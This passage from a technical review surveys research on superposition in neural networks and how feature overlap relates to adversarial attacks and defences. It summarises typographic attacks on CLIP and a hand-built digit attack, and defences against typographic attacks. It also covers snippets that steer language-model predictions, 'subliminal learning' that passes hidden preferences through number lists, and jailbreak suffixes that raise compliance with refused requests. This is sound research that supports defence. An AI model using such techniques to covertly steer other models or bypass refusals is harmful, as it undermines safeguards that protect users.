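| Photographs | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Measure | SAE reconstruction error with a fixed number of active latents | Effective number of features, F |
| SAE | 8, 16 or 32 latents active at a time | Penalty on the total size of the activations |
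| Early layers of robust networks | Lower error | F lower by up to 50% |
| Late layers of robust networks | Lower error | F higher by up to four times |
| Conclusion | Less superposition | Fewer features early, more features late |

The difference in tasks may explain part of the conflict. Telling 1,000 classes apart demands much more of a network than telling ten apart, so on Bereska and colleagues' account a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet is more likely to drop features. Their own results fit this idea, since the expansion in the late layers disappeared when they narrowed the CIFAR-10 network to a quarter of its width. Neither study applied both measures to the same network, so the explanation is untested.

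The measures could also give conflicting results for a single network, because reconstruction error depends on how many latents each image needs, while F depends on how many different latents all the images use between them.

If each image activated just one of a layer's 1,000 features, and each feature was activated equally often, an SAE with the right dictionary could reconstruct the layer's activations perfectly with one active latent per image. F would be 1,000. If every image activated the same ten features in varying amounts in another layer, an SAE limited to one active latent would reconstruct the activations poorly, but F would be about 10. The first layer looks simpler by reconstruction error but a hundred times more complex by F. If robust training moved the late layers of ResNet-18 towards the first pattern, both groups' measurements could be correct.

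### What else could lower the reconstruction error?

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests an alternative that Gorton and Lewis did not consider. Elimadi continued training copies of GPT-2 Small, a language model, on a billion tokens (words and word fragments), one copy normally and the others under attack. The attacks slightly changed the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, so an attacker who could only type text could not reproduce these changes exactly. The attacks raised the normally trained model's loss by 1.64 and the most robust model's by 0.36.

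SAEs reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error. The robust model also activated 26% fewer latents (1,196 against 1,612) on a task that involved completing sentences with the correct one of two names, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Both models were over 99% accurate on this task. These results agree with the earlier ones on ResNet-18.

But the robust model's activations also had more of their variance along a few directions, and this concentration tended to increase with robustness across seven models. Elimadi treats the concentration as independent evidence that robust models have simpler representations. It could also explain the lower reconstruction error, even if the overlap had not changed.

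A network could represent 100 features in directions at right angles, with no superposition. If all the directions have the same variance, any ten capture 10% of the total. If the variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the ten with the most variance capture 56%. If they fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the top ten capture 95%. Any method that describes activations with a few directions will do better as the variance becomes more concentrated. Rescaling by a mean and standard deviation does not remove this effect, because it leaves correlations between neurons in place.

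The two explanations are hard to separate because a network that dropped many weak features would have both less overlap and more concentrated variance. Shi and colleagues caution that reconstruction error has "untested confounds" that limit what it can show about the number of features or their interference. Both measures are also less reliable because SAEs tend to recover the wrong features.

Shi and colleagues propose a more direct measure, the packing degree. A researcher fixes a list of features, a required accuracy and a type of decoder. The packing degree is then the largest number of features with overlapping directions that a single decoder can read to that accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. For the two rare features that share one dimension, it is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one, which reads neither feature accurately.

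This measure needs a list of features and their directions, but not an SAE. Shi and colleagues found no report of it for any of the trained networks they surveyed. Comparing it between an ordinary and an adversarially trained copy of the same network would show whether the robust copy packs fewer of the listed features into each dimension. Finding out whether those features also interfere less would require comparing the overlaps themselves.

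## Can a person who knows a network's features build an attack by hand?

Someone who knows what a network's neurons respond to can predict a mistake and build an input that causes it, in some cases with only a pen. Projected gradient descent also finds attacks, but without showing why they work. Several attacks built from knowledge of a network's features have fooled large image classifiers. Most of them exploit associations that the network learned from its training data, rather than polysemantic overlap. The clearest attack on overlap targets a small digit classifier.

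### Pasting one thing into a picture of another

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used automatic descriptions of neurons to design attacks. They studied a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs by the kind of place they show. For each of 512 neurons near the end of the network, a program marked the parts of many photographs where the neuron was most active, then searched for a logical formula that picked out the same parts. For one neuron, the formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These descriptions are rough, since even when a formula could use ten concepts, the area it shared with the neuron averaged only about 10% of their combined area.

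A person can use the weights from these neurons to the class scores to guess which mistakes the network will make. The neuron for non-blue water raises the score for "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, the network's answer changed to "grotto". Another neuron raises the score for "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

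Mu and Andreas then showed the altered photographs to three other networks trained on the same data. The blue water often caused the same mistake, but the igloo did not. Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate. The igloo attack was quite reliable on the original network unless the igloo was very small. A similar attack that turned "street" into "fire escape" was less reliable.

They also attacked a network that classifies whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. One of its neurons responds to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and raises the score for "contradiction". The first sentence described three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the second was "The ladies are cooking". Changing the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network output "contradiction", although the first sentence doesn't specify whether anyone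 else was cooking.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, got their idea for an attack from synthetic images instead of neurons. They adjusted the internal activations of an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, until it produced a patch that made a ResNet-50 classify bees as flies. The patch covered a sixteenth of the photograph. Because it came from a generator, it contained shapes a person could describe, in this case coloured circles. The researchers guessed that a traffic light might have the same effect and pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97% confidence.

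That is one of their best results. For most pairs of classes they tried up to ten objects, and of 50 photographs they show only the six in which the network's confidence in the target class rose most. They measured the synthetic patches more thoroughly. They printed the ten best of 100 patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The network's confidence in the target class averaged 31%. Pasting an ordinary picture of the target class into a photograph gave an average of only 0.24%.

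### Writing on the picture

The simplest attacks of this kind work on CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match images with captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to the same idea in several forms. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

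Another neuron in CLIP responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog activated this neuron and made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" stuck to it. Researchers call these typographic attacks.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) later tested text-based attacks in *Dyslexify*. They added the name of a wrong class at a random position in each of a set of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and the accuracy of five CLIP models fell from 74–85% to 47–62%. On one set of melanoma images, added text lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions from 84.1% to 62.1%.

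### When a 3 and a 0 make a 5

In *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, Wilkinson and Anley tried to build an attack that relies on the arrangement of feature directions. They had 16 days for the work at NCC Group, a security company. The paper is undated but cites research from 2025, so it appeared that year or later. It may be a draft, since it still contains notes about graphs to add.

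The network classifies handwritten digits. Its first layer computes up to 128 features directly from the pixels, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive on any one image. The network then splits into two branches. In the first, a final layer converts the features directly into scores for the ten digits. The second compresses the features into two dimensions and rebuilds them with a bias and a ReLU, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, then passes them through the same final layer.

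The first branch is a good control because both branches start from the same features and end with the same layer, so any difference between their outputs must come from the squeeze. On ordinary digits the difference is small. The first branch is 95.8% accurate and the second is 94.3% accurate.

Nearly 40 of the 128 features remained in use after training. Most responded mainly to one digit, and all had to share the two-dimensional plane. Features for the same digit point in similar directions, and the features for 5 lie between those for 3 and 0. An input that contains parts of a 3 and a 0 should therefore register as a 5, just as two features of the pentagon together register as the feature between them.

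Wilkinson and Anley tested this in two ways. Because the first layer works directly on pixels, the weights of each feature form a picture of the input that activates it most. They added the picture for one feature of 0 to the picture for one feature of 3. In the plane, the result landed at (8.99, −3.41), in line with the features for 5. The rebuilt features included the four main ones for 5, and the second branch strongly classified the image as a 5. The first branch gave no digit a high score, but ranked 3 highest.

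They then drew a combined 3 and 0 by hand, using only fully black and fully white pixels. Before the squeeze, the drawing activated one feature for 0, two for 3 and no others. The squeeze mapped it to (1.38, −1.22), again closest to the features for 5, and the second branch again output 5. The two images are about 21 degrees apart in the plane, so the attack doesn't require an exact position or precise control of each pixel.

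Wilkinson and Anley expect such attacks to survive changes in lighting or viewing angle better than faint pixel patterns do, because the attacks use features the network relies on anyway, but they did not test this. They show two successful images for one trained network and give no success rate. A person would not see a 5 in either image, but might well notice that something was odd.

### From a digit classifier to a language model

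Wilkinson and Anley list four conditions for using the attack on a larger model. The model must have superposition, and its unrelated features must overlap enough for a manageable number of them to activate the target. The attacker must have a map of the features and be able to combine the chosen ones in a single input so that they are active in the same layer.

To find out whether overlaps stay large enough for an attack as networks grow, researchers trained toy networks with up to about 1,000 dimensions, in which each feature was present in 5% of inputs. For each feature, they found the other feature closest to its direction and measured how far the pair was from a right angle. The average fell to about 8 degrees (an overlap of about 0.14) as the networks grew, but rose again to about 12 degrees (about 0.21) between 256 and 512 dimensions. The researchers have no compelling explanation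 for the rise. At an overlap of 0.21, an attacker would need five such features at full strength to imitate the target. That estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because 0.21 is the average for each feature's closest neighbour, and other features overlap less.

Wilkinson and Anley also measured overlap in a published SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. For each latent, they sorted its overlaps with all the others. The largest overlap averaged 0.49, and the 27th largest averaged 0.25. Since 4 × 0.25 is 1, they estimate that any four of a latent's 27 closest latents could together activate it as strongly as the real concept does.

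The calculation assumes that later layers read a feature with a dot product, and that all four latents are active at full strength at once. More seriously, the overlaps seem too large to be accidental. If 65,000 directions were scattered at random in the 2,304 dimensions of the smallest Gemma 2 model, the largest overlap for each would be only about 0.10, and the 27th largest about 0.07. An attacker would then need about 14 features instead of four.

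The measured overlaps are several times larger, so many of them probably link related concepts, or pieces of one concept that the SAE split among several latents. Wilkinson and Anley say that separating such links from accidental overlap needs further work. The distinction matters to an attacker who wants to hide what an input is about, because activating "bomb" with "grenade", "fuse", "detonator" and "explosion" would leave the subject obvious.

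Combining the features may be the hardest part in a language model. Each token has its own activation vector, and features interfere only if they are present in the same vector. Attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, would therefore have to bring the chosen features together. The heads learned what to copy by training on ordinary text, where such combinations hardly ever occur, and Wilkinson and Anley say it is unclear how an attacker could make the heads do this. Image classifiers that combine features from the whole picture in their last layers look like easier targets. Wilkinson and Anley suggest that unrelated objects attached to a stop sign might make a self-driving car's network detect a green light, but nobody has demonstrated this.

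### Association or accident?

The dollar signs and the drawing of a 3 and a 0 both make a network detect something that isn't in the picture, but probably for different reasons. CLIP could learn to associate dollar signs with piggy banks from its training data, because both have to do with money. Overlap is accidental when two features are unrelated in the data and share part of a direction only because the layer has too few dimensions. Adding dimensions could remove accidental overlap, but the network would still learn to associate dollar signs with money.

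A dot product can't distinguish the two, because networks also give related concepts overlapping directions, as with "December" and "Christmas". Three kinds of experiment can help:

- **Give the layer more room.** If the mistake disappears, the lack of dimensions caused it.
- **Train other networks on the same data.** A mistake based on an association should usually recur, while an accidental one should depend on the random starting weights.
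- **Change the data.** If the mistake disappears after the experimenter removes the examples that link the two concepts and retrains the network, it came from an association.

The table applies the available evidence to the attacks above.

| Attack | Evidence | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blue water gives "grotto" | Several networks trained on the same photographs make this mistake | Association |
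| "Nobody" gives "contradiction" | The word predicts that answer in the training sentences | Association |
| Dollar signs give "piggy bank" | One neuron responds to both, and both concern money | Association |
| A traffic light turns a bee into a fly | No decisive test | Unclear |
| An igloo gives "clean room" | The mistake did not carry over to other networks | Possibly accidental overlap |
| A 3 and a 0 give 5 | The branch without the squeeze does not answer 5 | Overlap |

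The igloo mistake is the best candidate for accidental overlap in a full-sized classifier, but the evidence is weak. Mu and Andreas call it an artefact of that one network, which could be true without its feature directions overlapping. The network may have learned to rely more than the others on bright white surfaces, which igloos and clean rooms share. The neuron's response to both doesn't establish overlap either, since neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap.

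The squeeze clearly causes the mistake in the digit attack, but the shapes of the digits may explain why the answer is 5. The lower half of a 5 looks much like the lower half of a 3, and a network may give similar digits neighbouring directions. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks on overlap can also transfer when the data lead networks to similar arrangements, so transfer does not prove an association.

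Retraining the digit classifier from several random starting points would show whether 5 always ends up between 3 and 0. If it does, someone could build the attack on their own copy and use it on a network they had never examined. Otherwise, they would need to map the features of each target.

### Keeping written text out of CLIP's answer

Several groups have used knowledge of CLIP's internal workings to defend it against typographic attacks. The versions they studied divide an image into patches, each with its own activation vector. Another vector, called the class token, collects information from the patches through attention heads and provides the final answer.

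Hufe and colleagues trained probes on the class token at every layer. The probes' accuracy at identifying the object in the picture rose gradually through the network. They could barely identify the added word in the early layers, but their accuracy on it rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end. A few attention heads in that half attend unusually strongly to patches that contain text.

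Dyslexify, their defence, stops some of these heads from writing to the class token and needs no retraining. It ranks the heads by how much of their attention goes to text and removes them one at a time, skipping any whose removal doesn't help against attacks. It stops before accuracy on unaltered images falls by 1 percentage point. In the smallest model, it removed eight of 144 heads. Dyslexify raised accuracy on the ImageNet images with added text by 17 to 22 percentage points. On the melanoma images, it raised accuracy under attack from 62.1% to 81.4%.

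Dyslexify's main drawback is that it makes the models much worse at reading. Their accuracy on a test of recognising printed words fell by roughly 8 to 30 points. A simpler defence also did better on the ImageNet attacks. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find writing in each image, then blurred the writing before passing the image to CLIP. This gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify in all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, with almost no loss on unaltered images. The detector has to run on every image, though, while Dyslexify changes the model once.

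Dyslexify protects only the class token. Systems that connect CLIP to a language model often also use the patch vectors, which still contain the text. Hufe and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. They argue this isn't feasible because written text does not allow the usual gradient methods, but an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works.

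Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressed SAE latents instead of attention heads. They selected latents that were more active on images with added text than on the same images without it, along with others whose directions overlapped with these by more than 0.2. They set the resulting 495 latents, out of the SAE's 49,152, to zero. Accuracy on three collections of typographic attacks rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

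Their results were close to those of Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token before each class name in CLIP's descriptions. The two methods together gave 73%, 67% and 88%. On the third collection, the combination did clearly better than either alone, so the two defences may correct partly different errors.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, described a way to find the text-carrying heads without labelled images. They trained a relative of the SAE with a separate encoder for each attention head, so that every latent belongs to one head, and collected the images that activate each latent most. The images for a latent that represents Siamese cats look alike, while those for a latent that represents writing may show a book, a bottle and a street sign, with little in common except text. Heads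 whose latents have unusually dissimilar images are therefore likely to carry text. For a second score, they added text at a known position and measured how much that part of the image contributes to each latent.

Liu and colleagues suppressed the selected heads in five CLIP models and compared the results with earlier defences. The table gives average accuracy over the five models. The last three columns show accuracy on collections of typographic attacks, many of them written on sticky notes.

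| Defence | Unaltered ImageNet photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by added text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Image similarity, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

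The largest gain for any one model and collection was 46.9 points. Choosing heads by image similarity lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by an average of 1 point, but by about 3 points in the largest model. The version in the last row suppresses a head only if its output is much larger than it usually is on images without text. This reduced the loss in the largest model to 0.4 points but gave somewhat less protection. This version still uses some labels, because Liu and colleagues set its threshold by measuring accuracy on attacked images whose correct classes they knew.

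The selected heads may carry more than words. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the second score ranked the heads in nearly the same order. In the smallest model, even a plain border gave a similar ranking. The score therefore detects what writing looks like, and sometimes just a conspicuous edge, rather than what a word means.

These defences work because CLIP can recognise most objects without the heads that carry text. They would not work against the digit attack, which uses features the classifier needs to recognise ordinary 3s and 0s.

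## Do unrelated concepts trigger one another in language models?

Wilkinson and Anley measured large overlaps between SAE latents in Gemma 2 but did not try to use them. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tried to use such overlaps in *Signal in the Noise*, first on two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, and then on models up to a thousand times larger. They found that pushing a model towards one concept can make words for an apparently unrelated concept more likely. It is harder to show that overlap causes this, or that the concepts really are unrelated.

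### Finding the pairs and measuring the effect

Both small models have published SAEs for every layer, each with 32,768 latents. Gong and colleagues measured the overlap between the latents' decoder directions. To compare meanings, they had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of what activates each latent. A second model converted the descriptions into vectors that lie close together when the texts mean similar things. Gong and colleagues then clustered the latents by meaning and paired each target latent only with latents from other clusters. Strong overlap is rare. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of pairs overlap by less than 0.1.

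To measure whether one latent triggers another, the researchers listed the tokens that activate the target latent most strongly. They then gave the model an unfinished sentence that such a token could complete, such as "In the weekend, we are going to" for a latent that responds to places. The score is

c = Σ p(t) · s(t), summing over every token t in the vocabulary,

where p(t) is the probability that t comes next and s(t) is its similarity to the closest target token. The effect of an intervention is the percentage change in c. A second measure simply adds up the probabilities of the target tokens.

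The same change can look much larger on one measure than on the other. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 10%, "home" 50% and "sleep" 40%, and their similarities to place names are 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The score is 0.29. If an intervention moves 5 percentage points from "sleep" to "Paris", the score rises by about 16%, but the total probability of place names rises by 50%. A token's rise from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase on the second measure but barely changes the first.

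### Four interventions

The first intervention adds a multiple of the unrelated latent's direction to the activations. If later layers read the target with a dot product, a push of 20 with an overlap of 0.4 should change its readout by 8. Consistent with this, latents with more overlap shifted the predictions further towards the target in both models, and the relationship held when Gong and colleagues controlled for the similarity of the descriptions. In Pythia-70M, pushing along a latent for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points after the prompt "In the next week, we will go to".

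The effects were about 100 times smaller in GPT-2 Small. Many of its target latents barely affected the output even when the researchers pushed along their own directions. Excluding such targets in both models narrowed the gap to about tenfold.

For the second intervention, Gong and colleagues took a token that strongly activates the unrelated latent and pushed along its gradient at that layer. The effects were about ten times larger but no longer depended much on the overlap. The target's own gradient should have worked best if overlap were responsible, but it worked less well than those of the unrelated latents. Gong and colleagues suggest that token gradients do not follow the overlaps between SAE latents, which are themselves somewhat arbitrary. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes their strongest intervention poor evidence that overlap is responsible.

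The third method needs only text, whereas the first two require access to the model's activations. The researchers took snippets that strongly activate the unrelated latent but contain no words related to the target, and put them before the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, putting "(placement from placement)" before "In the next weekend we will go to" raised the probability of "Paris" by 1.1 percentage points. The shift again grew with the overlap, but was weaker than when the researchers edited the activations. They adjusted the snippets and recorded the best case for each, so the results indicate what a patient attacker could achieve rather than the effect of a typical snippet.

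The fourth intervention multiplies a single neuron's activation by a number between 0 and 20. Neurons linked to more clusters of latents generally had more influence on the output. Amplifying the few "super-neurons" linked to over 500 clusters changed the predictions dramatically, but silencing them had less effect than silencing less polysemantic neurons. Part of this asymmetry comes from the test itself, since multiplying an activation by 20 changes it 19 times as much as silencing it does. The experiment is also weak evidence about overlap, because neurons can be polysemantic without it.

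### Do the pairs carry over to larger models?

Gong and colleagues then took text chosen for its overlaps in the two small models and tested it on three larger ones. A trial succeeded if the text moved words of the target type into the model's 30 most likely next tokens. Each cell in the table gives the success rate for high-overlap text, followed by the rate for random text.

| Target words | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
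|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 20.8% / 18.2% | 12.7% / 10.7% | 28.2% / 24.5% |
| Numbers | 31.9% / 30.6% | 29.9% / 27.2% | 8.9% / 7.1% |
| Science | 20.1% / 17.9% | 20.4% / 20.2% | 48.2% / 42.2% |
| People | 19.2% / 16.9% | 25.4% / 25.0% | 21.9% / 19.6% |
| Animals | 42.8% / 40.9% | 41.0% / 38.5% | 32.8% / 31.4% |
| Emotions | 27.9% / 29.4% | 13.9% / 13.5% | 44.9% / 40.4% |
| Colours | 22.0% / 21.0% | 13.6% / 15.7% | 19.1% / 18.4% |
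| Times | 25.6% / 26.0% | 25.1% / 23.6% | 36.9% / 37.7% |

High-overlap text did better in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. But the average gain was only 1.5 percentage points. For locations in Llama-3.1-70B, one of the better results, an attacker would get one extra success in about 27 attempts. The effect was not significant for colours in any of the three models, and it was significant for emotions and times in only one model each.

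Results on the small models make these gains harder to interpret. Text chosen for overlaps found in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small outperformed random text in only 9 of 16 comparisons on those same two models, where overlap should matter most. The "random" words were those left in the vocabulary after the researchers removed words linked to overlapping latents, so they may differ in other ways, such as how common they are. The measure is also noisy. In Gemma-2-9B, text related to animals brought up animal words 26.1% of the time, compared with 38.5% for random text.

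Token gradients did much better. Once the researchers had tuned the strength, the gradients moved locations, names or emotion words into Llama-3.1-8B's ten most likely tokens over 95% of the time. The researchers call the larger models "black boxes" because the method needs no SAE for them, but it does require computing gradients and editing activations inside the model. At a quarter of their original strength, 174 location vectors also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for passages, by an average of 2.77% from a baseline of 77.2%. Some vectors lowered accuracy by less than 1% and still changed predictions noticeably.

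### How much of the overlap is accidental?

Gong and colleagues collected 459,229 pairs of latents that overlap by more than 0.4, have dissimilar descriptions, and have a counterpart in the other small model. They asked two language models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3, to look for a hidden relation in each pair. At least one of them found a plausible relation in 27.7% of the pairs. Some of these relations come from spelling. For example, one latent responds to playing cards and its partner to economic study authors, including one named Card. For other pairs, such as "New Guinea" and file compression, neither model found a relation.

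The 27.7% depends heavily on which model judges the pairs, since GPT-5-mini labeled 26.8% of pairs as related and DeepSeek-V3 only 9.5%. In a second test, GPT-5-mini compared two pairs instead of giving a yes-or-no answer for each. The descriptions were about equally dissimilar in both pairs, but one pair had high overlap and the other had overlap below 0.1. GPT-5-mini picked the high-overlap pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overlapping latents therefore tend to be somewhat more related than their descriptions suggest.

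Lack of room probably doesn't explain the overlap in the remaining 72% of pairs either. Activations in Pythia-70M have 512 dimensions, where two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04. An overlap of 0.4 is about nine times that. A layer with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, and if the directions were random, probably none would overlap that much. The pairs also occur in two separately trained models, which would be unlikely if the overlaps were accidental.

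Training may have pushed the directions together for reasons that the latents' short descriptions leave out. For example, two latents may both respond to words that follow a bracket, even though their descriptions mention only topics. Gong and colleagues speculate that "Beethoven" overlaps with words for frustration because texts about him mention his deafness. The SAEs may also have created some of the overlap by splitting features or finding the wrong directions.

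An attacker who wants to hide an input's purpose needs only a link that a reader wouldn't notice, whether or not it comes from accidental overlap. Most of these pairs would qualify. But if the links come from the training text, a wider network would probably learn many of them too.

### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a language model that preferred owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the lists, and it also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them.

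*It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposes an explanation based on the model's last layer. This layer scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation vector h and the token's direction, just as a classification head scores classes. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but h has only a few thousand dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Researchers call this constraint the softmax bottleneck.

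If the teacher raises the score of "owl" by moving h along the direction for "owl", it also raises the score of any number whose direction overlaps with that one, such as "087", so "087" appears slightly more often in the lists. Training on the lists raises the score of "087" in the student, which also raises the score of "owl". Zur and colleagues call this token entanglement.

"It's Owl in the Numbers" showed that mentioning a number in a prompt can change a model's choice of animal without any training. When Qwen2.5-7B was told "You love the number 23", the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals. Training a student model on number lists from a teacher model that liked the animal had worked for 7, and the two methods often succeeded or failed on the same animals. In GPT-4.1 nano, keeping unlikely tokens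 out of the teacher's lists cut the success rate for owls from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens contribute to the training effect but do not fully explain it.

Readers of the forum version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out that none of these experiments measured whether the directions for "owl" and "087" overlap. One added that a shortage of dimensions need not cause much overlap. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by less than 0.02, and the largest of 100,000 such overlaps would be only about 0.07. Another noted that shuffling the numbers between lists in the original experiments had sharply reduced the transfer. If individual numbers carried the preference, their order should matter little.

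### Testing token entanglement

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) provides the best evidence that overlap in the last layer can carry a preference from one model to another. Madl trained a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven" or "owl", then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for all the other tokens. The training never directly rewarded the student for producing the favoured token, but in Pythia-410M that token's probability rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

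Madl then edited the student's direction for that token to remove its overlap with the closest tokens, and the probability fell below 0.001. Removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Madl also left the 100 closest tokens out of the training loss, which reduced the probability from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency did not change the probability.

But these neighbours are mostly related words. The closest tokens to "seven" are "eight", "nine" and "six", and those to "owl" include "eagle". Madl also tested whether the softmax bottleneck determines the strength of the effect. If it does, models with more dimensions per token should show less transfer. Instead, transfer grew with model size in the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the model with the fewest dimensions per token, Gemma-3-270M, showed the least transfer.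 The experiments support the idea that overlap carries the effect, but they suggest that the overlap comes more from similarity of meaning than from a shortage of dimensions.

Madl came closer to the original setting by passing on a preference for one digit through lists of numbers. The digit's probability rose from 0.00015 to 0.017, and removing its overlap with other numbers eliminated the effect. But a digit is already related to other numbers, so this result is much less surprising than passing on a preference for owls through numbers.

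A number's overlap with an animal in the last layer predicts little about how strongly the number promotes that animal. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) compared 18 animals with 1,110 number tokens and found that the correlation between overlap and promotion averaged 0.188 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.108 in Llama-3.1-70B. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 3.5% of the variation. If tokens are entangled, the numbers an animal promotes should also promote that animal. The correlation between these two effects averaged only 0.11 in the 8B model and 0.08 in the 70B model, and it was not positive in two Qwen models, which split numbers into digits.

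Velmurugan also copied activations between prompts that named different favourite numbers. Swapping the activation vector at the answer position halfway through the network was enough to change most of the number's influence on the choice of animal in the 70B model, but did almost nothing in the 8B model. The larger model therefore computes much of the link between numbers and animals well before its last layer.

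The same overlaps can exist without one concept triggering another. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) tested 20 animals in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In the version trained to follow instructions, "you love" followed by a suitable number made 18 of the animals more likely than an empty prompt did. In the base version, which lacks that training, this happened for only one animal, although the two versions have nearly identical token directions. This may be because the base version doesn't treat "you love 23" as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah suggest a control with neutral wording, such as "the number is 23", but did not run it.

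They also tested 56 animals in the instruction-following version. Of these, 52 became more likely when measured by the ratio of the two probabilities, but only 41 did when measured by the difference. The mismatch is puzzling because the ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is above 0.

An informal test in *Was it Owl a Dream* found that an animal's score rose from layer to layer in Llama-3.2-1B while the scores of its supposedly entangled numbers stayed flat. Telling the model to love an animal also tended to move all the numbers' scores together, so the "entangled" ones may just be the upper end of random variation. The author calls these results inconclusive.

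### What else could carry the owl?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed vector that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and that training the student on the teacher's number lists shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists eliminated almost all of the preference transfer. They also cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which the student still acquired the preference when trained only on tokens that were not entangled with it.

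This account still allows some kinds of overlap. If the teacher's activations shift by a vector v, each number's score changes by the dot product of v with that number's direction. The lists therefore contain many faint traces of v, and a student with the same internal layout can recover v from them. This requires the numbers to overlap with v, but no particular number has to overlap with "owl". Madl likewise found that a single direction in the activations explained about 99.5% of the variation in how much different tokens' scores rose, and regards the two accounts as describing the same mechanism.

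The transfer also depends on how the student is trained and prompted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition depends on a setting called its rank. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also varied with the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. LoRA leaves the token directions in the last layer unchanged, so their overlaps cannot by themselves explain these differences.

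### Suffixes that act as features

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that makes a language model more likely to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Many such strings look like nonsense, but *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) argues that they can contain meaningful features. It also reports that features taken from harmless data can have the same effect as an adversarial suffix.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the SAE latents that different suffixes activate most strongly. For pairs of suffixes, the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents across the two lists averaged 0.36, compared with 0.09 for a suffix and random text. If each list had 20 latents, two suffixes would share about 11, while a suffix and a random text would share about three. Suffixes made using different models also shared latents, but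 fewer than suffixes made using models from the same family.

Shared latents suggest that suffixes work through features the model already has, but they do not show that unrelated features combine to trigger compliance, as features 1 and 3 trigger feature 2 in the pentagon. The suffixes may activate a compliance feature directly, or the shared latents may only respond to odd strings. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to find the direction that controls refusal, measure its overlap with the shared latents, and check whether removing the overlap stops the suffixes from working.

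## Do backdoor triggers use directions that ordinary inputs also use?

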